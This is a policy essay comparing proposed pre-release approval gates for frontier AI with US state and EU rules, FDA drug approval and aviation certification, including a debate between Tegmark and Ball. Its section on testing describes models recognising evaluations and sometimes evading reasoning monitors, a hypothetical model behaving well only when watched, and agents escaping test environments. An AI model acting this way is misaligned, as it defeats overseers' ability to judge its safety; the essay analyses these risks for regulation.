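American states have chosen transparency rules instead. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It can face penalties for lying or breaking these rules. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, the RAISE Act, dropped that ban and followed California's approach. Amodei counts Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, as transparency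 legislation too.

New York's experience fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. That similarity made the laws easier to pass, but they probably changed the companies' behaviour less as a result.

The EU's AI Act goes further, but it doesn't require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. Since August 2025, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to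 show that they comply, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead only if it judges that the model meets them.

A company could write a respectable framework without making its models safe enough. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the framework reduced risks to acceptable levels. The sample suggests that a company can produce much of the required document without settling how much risk is too much. It doesn't prove that the rules are too weak, because METR also cautioned that the sample might not fully comply with either set of rules.

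In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. A standard also has to be public for outsiders to check whether companies meet it. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the text.

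### Tegmark and Ball on whether a gate can work

Tegmark and Ball raised many of the arguments about these designs when they debated on Shapira's podcast in November 2025. Ball thought that requiring AI to meet a safety standard before release would be expensive, that the government would run the process badly, and that it might even make AI less safe.

Ball's objection that a law would have to define superintelligence has turned out to matter less for gates than for bans. He expected lawmakers to end up allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 because it seemed too scary. Tegmark replied that a gate doesn't need a definition, and the designs in the table support him, since they rely on compute, revenue, hazard levels or the type of service. But a bill that Senator Sanders unveiled in September 2026 does need one. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police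 the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Ball's more difficult challenge was about what a developer could prove. He pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for many positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. A general AI system has so many uses that Ball didn't see what the equivalent statements would be. Tegmark answered that the government need only set the overall limit and let companies work out how to meet it. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show by calculation that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years.

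Engineers can make that calculation because they know roughly how often the parts fail. If a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 100, both will fail about once in 10,000 years, provided the same fault doesn't disable both. Similarly, two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would together miss only 0.01% if they failed independently, but a trick that gets past one will often get past the other. For loss of control, nobody has reliable failure rates to multiply. Ball therefore seems right that developers can't yet make a convincing overall statement about safety, though they can make narrower ones about particular safeguards.

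Ball and Tegmark came closer to agreement on Ball's fear that a safety standard would expand to cover harms such as job loss. Ball said he wouldn't worry much about the outcome if the Supreme Court voted only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, since he expected the justices to clear a plausible GPT-7 unanimously, though he still wouldn't support such a law. Tegmark proposed starting with one similarly narrow requirement, a quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government.

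Ball's concern seems reasonable given Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which lists a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets" as a harmful incident, alongside loss of control and attacks on infrastructure. The bill wouldn't let officials refuse a release on that ground, but a later law based on its programme might. Anthropic's framework is meant to prevent this by limiting the agency to four risks and letting developers challenge its decisions in court. These limits would help, though a future Congress could remove them.

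Ball also argued that people can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying them in confinement. If the law forbade that, he said, only an officially approved group could do the research, giving it a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology. He said his nightmare was tyranny rather than losing a race with China. Tegmark compared the work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval. He also thought theory could reveal some problems in advance. He and three students had calculated that a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario.

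This argument is stronger against a ban than against a safety standard before release, which lets the developer build and test the system first. But such a standard offers less protection against a system that could escape during development. A law requiring permission before training would address that danger earlier, and lawmakers would then have to answer Ball's question about who gets permission.

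Ball would mostly rely on courts and experience. He thinks companies should be free to release new technology unless they act with gross negligence or reckless disregard, and that standards should develop gradually in response to the harms that follow, perhaps over a decade or more. Tegmark agreed that this approach had worked for cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after deaths. He argued that it fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, and that a company could not compensate anyone if everyone were dead.

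Ball accepted that liability was not enough for catastrophes, and for the more foreseeable ones he preferred controls outside the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen each request for sequences from dangerous germs. This would protect against a would-be terrorist whichever model they used, even one no regulator had seen. But it wouldn't help much against hacking, which requires no physical supplies, or against a model acting on its own. Screening could be combined with a safety standard before release, and Anthropic's framework includes both kinds of measure.

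Ball also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. That is a good answer, because a safety standard before release is most useful when a well-meaning company doesn't know its product is dangerous.

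Much of their disagreement comes from how likely they think disaster is. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control without regulation above 90%. At Ball's figure, even a modest delay to new medicines could outweigh the benefit of a pre-release standard, while at Tegmark's almost no delay could. But Ball doesn't oppose outside scrutiny. He told Tegmark that he was open to companies making guarantees about how their models perform in tests, and two months later he co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies.

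### Why current tests make a poor pass mark

A gate's decisions can only be as good as its tests, whoever runs it. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among its main challenges and urges agencies and companies to improve their methods before a gate takes effect. In its framework, Anthropic calls the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline and acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

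Tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. A model that helps a tester break into a bank's computers has shown that ability, but if it fails, a more skilled user might still succeed with better instructions, additional software or more time. Twenty testers who each spend 40 hours on a model put in 800 hours, which a million users can exceed in the first minute after release. A developer may also connect the model to new tools later, so approval would need to lapse when the product changed substantially.

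Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026, reports that the model more often showed signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved well only because it was being watched.

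Suppose Heron takes a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Testers who run 1,000 tests will see about one forbidden action instead of ten, and will estimate the rate at 0.1%. If the standard allows 0.5%, Heron passes even though its true rate is twice the limit. More tests of the same kind will only make the testers more confident in the wrong number. For the same reason, the 3,000 failed attempts that would have cleared Heron's safeguards are good evidence only if they resemble real attacks.

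Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from ordinary use. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, or watch how it behaves on real work during internal deployment. Examiners inside the company would be well placed to do this. But evidence from internal use comes only after staff have started to rely on the model, which may be too late if the danger is that it escapes or sabotages their work.

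Testing a model before release can itself cause harm. The Commons committee reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes how an autonomous hack involving OpenAI models led members of Congress to push for mandatory tests before deployment. Such tests might catch a model with dangerous hacking skills before customers get it, but the testers would need secure facilities of their own to keep the model from escaping.

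A regulator that set a safety standard today would struggle to cover loss of control. If it demanded strong proof that a very capable model would stay under control, probably no developer could provide it, and the standard would amount to a ban on releasing such models. If it accepted clean test results, a model that recognised the tests could pass by behaving safely only while being tested. The regulator could set a more useful standard for biological weapons and hacking, because specialists can attack the safeguards directly and count how often they get through. It could reasonably start with those risks and add loss of control as the tests improve, but that would leave the danger Tegmark fears most until last.

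## Comparison with drug approval

People who want a safety standard before release often call it an "FDA for AI". Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required evidence that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 it has also required evidence that they work. Most drugs that enter human trials never go on sale. So a government can hold back a profitable industry's products until companies show that they are safe and effective. But the FDA relies on ways of measuring harm that took decades to develop, and frontier AI may not have an equivalent.

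### How a drug reaches American patients

A company first tests a possible drug in the laboratory and on animals, and most candidates go no further. Before testing one on people, the company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to let the trials begin, and it rarely puts them on hold. A local board of scientists and laypeople must also approve the plans and make sure participants understand the risks.

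The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes three phases of trials before approval:

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
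| 3 | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

If these rates applied to the same group of drugs, only 6 or 7 of every 100 that entered Phase 1 would get through Phase 3. A review of drug development methods, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, puts the share that win approval at about 10%. The odds also depend on the disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

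A company with good results then applies to sell the drug. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, specialists review the data while inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld results, and the agency decides within six to ten months. If the agency approves the drug, it works with the company on a label that describes how to use the drug.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale, because trials can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill no one in a trial where 3,000 people take it. Once a million people have taken the drug, it will have killed about 100 of them, and doctors may notice the pattern.

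The trials typically take about ten times as long as a ten-month FDA review. The Biotech Review's *The Fast Track Paradox* gives a median of 8.3 years in clinical development for 405 innovative drugs approved between 2010 and 2020, though a few took less than three years and others more than twenty.

Failed drugs account for much of the cost of drug development. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a new drug cost $173 million on average. The figure rose to $516 million including drugs that failed, and to $879 million after adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Estimates vary widely. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* found a median of $708 million for 38 drugs approved in 2019, but a mean of $1.31 billion, because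 a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

A leading AI company could pay a bill of that size more easily than it could accept the delay. At the median pace, a drug that entered trials in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would be only about halfway to approval four years later.

### The disasters behind the 1938 and 1962 laws

Until 1938, the US federal government could remove a dangerous medicine from sale but generally could not stop a company from launching one. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had tested the product's flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

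Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Thalidomide tested this arrangement. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the US. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly judged the safety evidence inadequate, and each time the review period started again. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

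Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA had not approved the drug for sale at the time, and it counted 17 affected births in the US. Survivors have argued that this count is too low, but no serious estimate is near the figure of over 100,000 American babies that Tegmark gave in his debate with Ball.

The correct story is a better argument for requiring evidence before release than Tegmark's version. A 1938 US law required evidence before a drug could be sold, one reviewer enforced it, and American families mostly escaped a disaster that struck West Germany and Britain. But the law hardly touched experimental use. Merrell had given thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials, and about 20,000 Americans took them. A rule on AI releases would similarly leave a company free to use a new model internally.

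The 1962 law closed this gap by giving the FDA control over human trials. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, and to wait for the agency's explicit approval instead of an automatic deadline. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but his bill had stalled until the thalidomide scandal, so this law, like the earlier one, owed much to a disaster.

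### What the FDA can rely on

The most detailed study of whether this system would suit AI is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell. Carpenter and Ezell argue that compulsory testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Companies test carefully because the regulator can refuse approval, and the regulator can make an informed decision because it has the test results.

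Drug companies also earn most of their profits from their newest products. Even a rich company therefore wants the trust of the agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive would probably work on AI companies too, since each depends on its next model to keep up with its rivals. Several other conditions fit AI less well:

| What drug approval needs | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
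| An identifiable product | Usually a particular molecule | A model that developers and customers can modify |
| Identifiable companies | One sponsor files each application | A few well-known developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the danger | Established measures of harms such as liver damage | Few reliable measures of catastrophic risk |
| Tests that the regulator can observe | Registered trials, usually in hospitals | Tests largely inside the company |
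| Little scope for secret products | Doctors and insurers avoid unapproved drugs | Large training runs may be detectable, but smaller changes may not |

Even with a compute threshold, the product would be hard to define, because a company can change a model's behaviour with additional training, called fine-tuning, or connect it to software that lets it carry out longer tasks. Requiring approval for every change would soon give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but if no changes required approval, a company could turn an approved model into a dangerous one.

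Changes to a model also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an incident with one version of a model may be of little use in predicting how the next version will behave. A model can also be dangerous before release. An abandoned drug generally does no harm in storage, whereas someone could steal an abandoned model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run or before a company operates the data centre where it stores its models.

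Their second concern is uncertainty about what could go wrong. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. The uncertainty about AI may be worse, because some of the possible events may not have occurred to anyone. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have well-tested ways to measure it, but AI testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour look mainly for dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators made a similar mistake before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

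Carpenter and Ezell warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. They argue that a regulator should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

The comparison with drugs also fits poorly because AI risks can spread across borders. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, so one country can protect its patients by refusing approval. A model developed under weak rules in one country could harm people everywhere, which makes international agreement more important for AI than for drugs. Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. The drug industry gives some reason for hope, because Europe once had looser standards than the US and later tightened them.

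Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet, but could develop. The main obstacles, in their view, are that regulators would struggle to enforce testing and limits on development, and that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug reviewers depend on. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study them further.

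In the meantime, governments could require developers to register models and report incidents, and use what they learn to design better tests. They could also detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. Drug regulation developed in this gradual way over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before regulators learn enough to prevent it.

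Since 2024, California, New York and the EU have adopted reporting rules of the kind they describe, and tests of Mythos Preview found serious hacking abilities before its release. But models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Approving models or their uses

If regulators can't define every danger of a general model, they could approve particular uses of it. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from experts on drugs, law and computing, finds that FDA methods fit applications best. A regulator can check whether a product that reads X-rays finds tumours, but it may be impossible to list every harm the underlying base model could cause. The memo suggests that financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread through a system, may be a better guide for base models.

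The memo still describes approval before sale as potentially the strongest form of regulation. Companies have the most reason to cooperate when they need the regulator's consent, and the FDA becomes much less effective once a product is on the market. The AI Now Institute also values approval for the knowledge it produces. Drug companies study their products more thoroughly because the FDA demands the results, and AI companies might do the same under a similar requirement.

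The memo also proposes asking AI companies for evidence of benefit, which most proposals for an AI gate leave out. This could make approval much slower. Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials take years partly because they have to show that a drug works. A test only for catastrophic dangers could be much shorter. To prove the benefits of a general chatbot, a company would first have to decide which of its many uses to study.

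*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, reaches a different conclusion about base models. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares these models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, which includes pacemakers. It finds the models at least as complex and more novel, with risks that could be as severe and affect far more people. It therefore recommends an approval gate for base models and a second gate for some high-risk uses. The burden of proof would fall on developers, and outsiders would audit the models.

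The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings and that its methods may miss unexpected abilities. It also warns that high compliance costs could protect the largest AI companies from competition, and that a regulator might depend too much on the industry's experts.

Whether it is better to gate the base model or its applications depends on the harm. A regulator can check whether a medical chatbot recommends wrong doses by testing it with realistic questions from patients. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a general chatbot rather than a product approved for that purpose. A weakness in one model could also affect thousands of applications built on it. A gate on the base model is therefore better suited to the dangers that lead people to seek slower frontier releases, although AI Now is right that base models are harder to test.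 A gate on applications would delay medical and legal products without slowing the release of new frontier models.

### Patients, endpoints and a product that keeps changing

A drug trial tests whether a certain dose helps a certain group of patients. Before it starts, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge the drug, such as survival after five years. They usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. A frontier model has many groups of users and many possible outcomes, and nobody can release it in 500 societies, withhold it from 500 similar ones, and compare how many in each group suffer a catastrophe.

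Whether a drug is approved can depend on who will take it. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug was the same, but these patients had more to gain and the risk was easier to control. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model for vetted security teams but not for the public. Restricting access to a model would be harder than restricting access to a drug, because a thief could copy the weights and give them to anyone.

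Drug researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. They may measure whether a tumour shrinks, for example, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. AI tests depend on surrogates too. Testers check whether a model can help with some steps in making a weapon, since they can't wait for someone to use one. Cancer researchers can later compare tumour sizes with deaths to find out how good their surrogate was, but AI testers have no record of AI catastrophes to check theirs against.

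Drug approval also relies on the product staying the same. A tablet sold years after the trial should contain the same molecule as the one tested. AI developers change their models, instructions and filters after release, sometimes to make them safer. Requiring a long review of every change could leave the public exposed to a known flaw while the fix awaited approval.

The difference in speed makes this harder. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every five months and each needs a ten-month review. By the time the regulator approves one model, the developer will have finished two more, or about 19 more if the process takes eight years. Even if regulators reviewed several models at once, the public would always have a much older model than the developer's staff.

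Copying drug law would make an AI gate stricter in one respect than most proposals. The FDA intervenes before a company first tests an experimental drug on people, years before it can sell the drug. A comparable AI rule would require permission before ordinary staff used a new model, and might then allow a small trial, a larger one and finally general release. This would cover much of the internal use that a gate at release misses. But small trials would offer less protection than they do with drugs, because one employee with a dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to take part.

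### The FDA's own trouble with generative AI

The FDA faces some of these problems itself as companies develop medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none with generative AI. Older medical AI often has a narrow job. If a program looks for broken bones in X-rays, testers can run it on thousands of X-rays for which doctors already know the answer. A medical chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time.

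In a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, the FDA acknowledged that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual tests to be practical. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency is considering an approach that resembles the way doctors qualify. The device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the device's performance in more realistic conditions, for example by running it in a working hospital without letting its answers affect patients' care.

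The comparison with doctors is appealing but limited. An exam can be short because people who pass it usually share a lot of common sense that the examiners don't test. A model might answer difficult questions correctly and then make a mistake that no doctor would make.

The FDA would judge the finished device for its intended use, rather than the base model alone. This approach is close to AI Now's position and makes sense for an agency responsible for medical products, but it leaves the base model's general dangers to someone else.

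The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes ideas such as repeating the standard tests and having clinicians review samples of the device's work. This could be a reasonable trade for a device that might occasionally give one patient bad advice, because the company could correct the fault after a few cases, but it would be a poor one for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

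The FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices, but Lenz, who advises companies on device rules, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also finds a more basic gap in the paper, which doesn't explain how a company should define acceptable performance for a product whose answers vary. The agency is still asking for advice on endpoints and sample sizes.

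Another problem is that a device maker may build on another company's model, which that company can update at any time. The FDA already lets device makers seek approval in advance for certain planned changes and the tests they will run. It now asks how they could detect unplanned changes. It also suggests that AI developers could send it confidential information about their models to consult when reviewing devices built on them. But developers would do this voluntarily, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

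None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is for discussion only and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. For medical AI more generally, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and important guidance years after that. The new paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. If an experienced regulator needs this long to settle its approach to medical chatbots, a new agency would probably struggle to set a standard for frontier models quickly.

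Companies have found ways to avoid FDA review. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. General chatbots also fall outside the FDA's remit, although many people ask them about their health. The agency may therefore be holding back products designed and tested for medicine while patients use chatbots that nobody has approved for medical use. A review requirement for frontier AI could have a similar effect if developers kept their models just below its threshold.

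### Deaths from slow approval

Critics of the FDA argue that delaying good drugs also causes deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Beta-blockers became the standard example. When the FDA approved one for heart attack survivors in 1981, it expected the drug to save at least 7,000 lives a year, and critics multiplied that number by how many years Europeans had already had such drugs. In 1985 the policy analyst Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000.

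The agency's incentives make such losses plausible. If an approved drug kills people, their families can blame the FDA, but people who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it could have saved them. An AI regulator would face similar incentives, since everyone would notice a disaster from a model it had approved, but few would notice that a cure had arrived a year late.

Defenders reply that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law can't account for the whole decline. They add that many of the missing drugs may have been useless. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products it had cleared on safety evidence alone and found that roughly 1,000 lacked good evidence that they worked.

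Critics also tend to count drugs that turned out well. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Europe, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The FDA can also approve drugs too easily. It cleared the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

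The best evidence may come from a change in 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Both findings can be true if extra staff make reviews better as well as faster, but a fixed deadline encourages them to approve drugs before they have answered every question.

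Testing can also be much quicker in an emergency. Pfizer's Covid vaccine went from its first volunteers to emergency authorisation in less than eight months. About 40,000 Americans died of Covid during the three weeks between the company's application and the FDA's decision. An earlier decision would have prevented fewer deaths than that, because the first doses were scarce and took time to work.

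The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes the same general argument about generative AI devices, warning that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents companies that would sell these tools, so it has an interest in faster approval, but keeping useful tools from patients does harm them. Delaying a frontier model probably does less harm to each user than delaying a lifesaving drug does to each patient, because most users can keep using the previous model. But many more people use AI, and delaying a model that speeds up medical research could indirectly affect patients who have never used one.

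### When a delay is worth its cost

The drug debate suggests a simple test for AI. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause serious harm if the company releases it immediately, *s* the share of that danger that testing would find and prevent, *H* the cost of the harm, and *B* the benefits that people lose while they wait. A delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *B*.

Suppose that testing Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, takes four months. People could use the older model in the meantime, so the only loss is the extra value Heron would have provided. If that value is $1.5 billion a month, the delay costs $6 billion. The table shows how likely serious harm must be for the delay to break even.

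| Cost of the harm | Tests catch 10% of the danger | Tests catch 40% | Tests catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 60% | 15% | 7.5% |
| $1 trillion | 6% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| $10 trillion | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.075% |

If Heron has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and the tests catch 40% of the danger, they prevent an expected $4 billion of harm. That is less than the $6 billion cost of waiting. If the chance is 2%, the tests prevent an expected $8 billion of harm and the delay is worth it.

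An eight-year delay, typical for a drug, would be much harder to justify. If Heron kept its value for all eight years, the delay would cost $144 billion. At the same catch rate, the chance of a $1 trillion disaster would have to be 36% for the delay to break even. Heron would soon become obsolete, so the loss from delaying it alone would be smaller, but a rule that delayed every model by eight years would continue to impose costs.

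If extinction is possible, the result depends heavily on how good the tests are. Suppose Heron has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion. Tests that caught 40% of the danger would prevent $32 billion of expected harm, easily enough to justify a four-month delay. Tests that caught 5% would prevent only $4 billion. Current tests measure loss of control so poorly that 5% may be closer to the truth. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in ten million, and at the lower probability even the better tests would not justify the delay.

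The calculation also counts only harm that the delay prevents. If Heron could cause half of the expected harm while staff used it internally, a gate at release would not prevent that half. Nor would it prevent harm that a rival would cause by releasing an equally dangerous model anyway. However, a delay could be more valuable than the formula suggests if it gives software maintainers time to fix flaws, even when the tests find nothing.

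A regulator also has to decide when to stop testing. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion, so catching each percentage point of the danger is worth $100 million. A month of testing that costs $1.5 billion therefore has to catch at least 15 more points. Suppose the first month catches 25% of the danger, the second brings the total to 42%, and the third to 50%. The second month adds 17 points and is just worth it, but the third adds only 8 and isn't. With these numbers the regulator should release Heron after two months, unless the tests have changed its estimate of the danger.

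## Comparison with aviation, nuclear power and other product rules

Drug regulators learn most from clinical trials. Aviation and nuclear regulators can't run trials of crashes and meltdowns, so they judge safety in advance by other methods. American car makers can sell new models without first getting government approval. Whether any of these systems would suit frontier AI depends largely on whether people can measure its hazards, learn from past accidents, test its parts separately and recall a bad product.

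### Aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the US first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on which regulations apply, including special conditions for features that the regulations don't cover. The two then agree how the company will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. If the company shows this, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approval, and so do the airline, its pilots and its mechanics. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years.

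The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by the harm they would cause and sets a maximum probability for each group.

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
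| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic that British officials did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic faults and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. AI has no equivalent of the accident rate they started from.

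Nobody could confirm such a low rate with test flights. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 1,000 years. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and combine the results.

In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once in 10 million hours and its backup once in 250,000. Mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours, and nobody notices if it breaks between checks. On a flight of two and a half hours, the main part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing, and there is up to a 1 in 250 chance that the backup is already broken, so both fail on about one flight in a billion. The FAA would accept that rate but still object to the design, because the chance of a hidden fault like this must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would meet that limit. The filters around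 an AI model can also fail unnoticed, so a regulator could require similar checks.

With narrow exceptions, the FAA won't accept a design in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe. A low calculated probability isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency supplies accepted probabilities for many events, such as one lavatory fire per 4 million flights. Where it has none, the manufacturer must justify its own figure or assume that the event will occur. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA decided that evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

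An AI regulator could learn more from the evacuation rule than from the one-in-a-billion limit. Even if nobody can calculate the chance that a model escapes control, the regulator could require specific safeguards, such as an independent way to shut the model down. These would help only if even a very capable model could not get round them.

Aircraft software has caused a similar difficulty. In 1998 an advisory group worried that the usual methods might not cover complex, highly integrated systems. The FAA therefore also examines how a company specifies, writes and checks its software, an approach called development assurance. An AI regulator could examine training records in the same way, although a model learns much of its behaviour from data, whereas engineers write aircraft software to a specification.

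Aviation partly supports both sides of Shapira's debate. Ball was right that regulators examine parts closely, and even examine how information about risk moves through a supplier. Tegmark was right that a limit on failures can leave the manufacturer free to choose its design. But both approaches need parts that engineers can test separately. A developer can test a filter or an access control by itself, but can't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry and certify it separately, as engineers can with a turbine blade.

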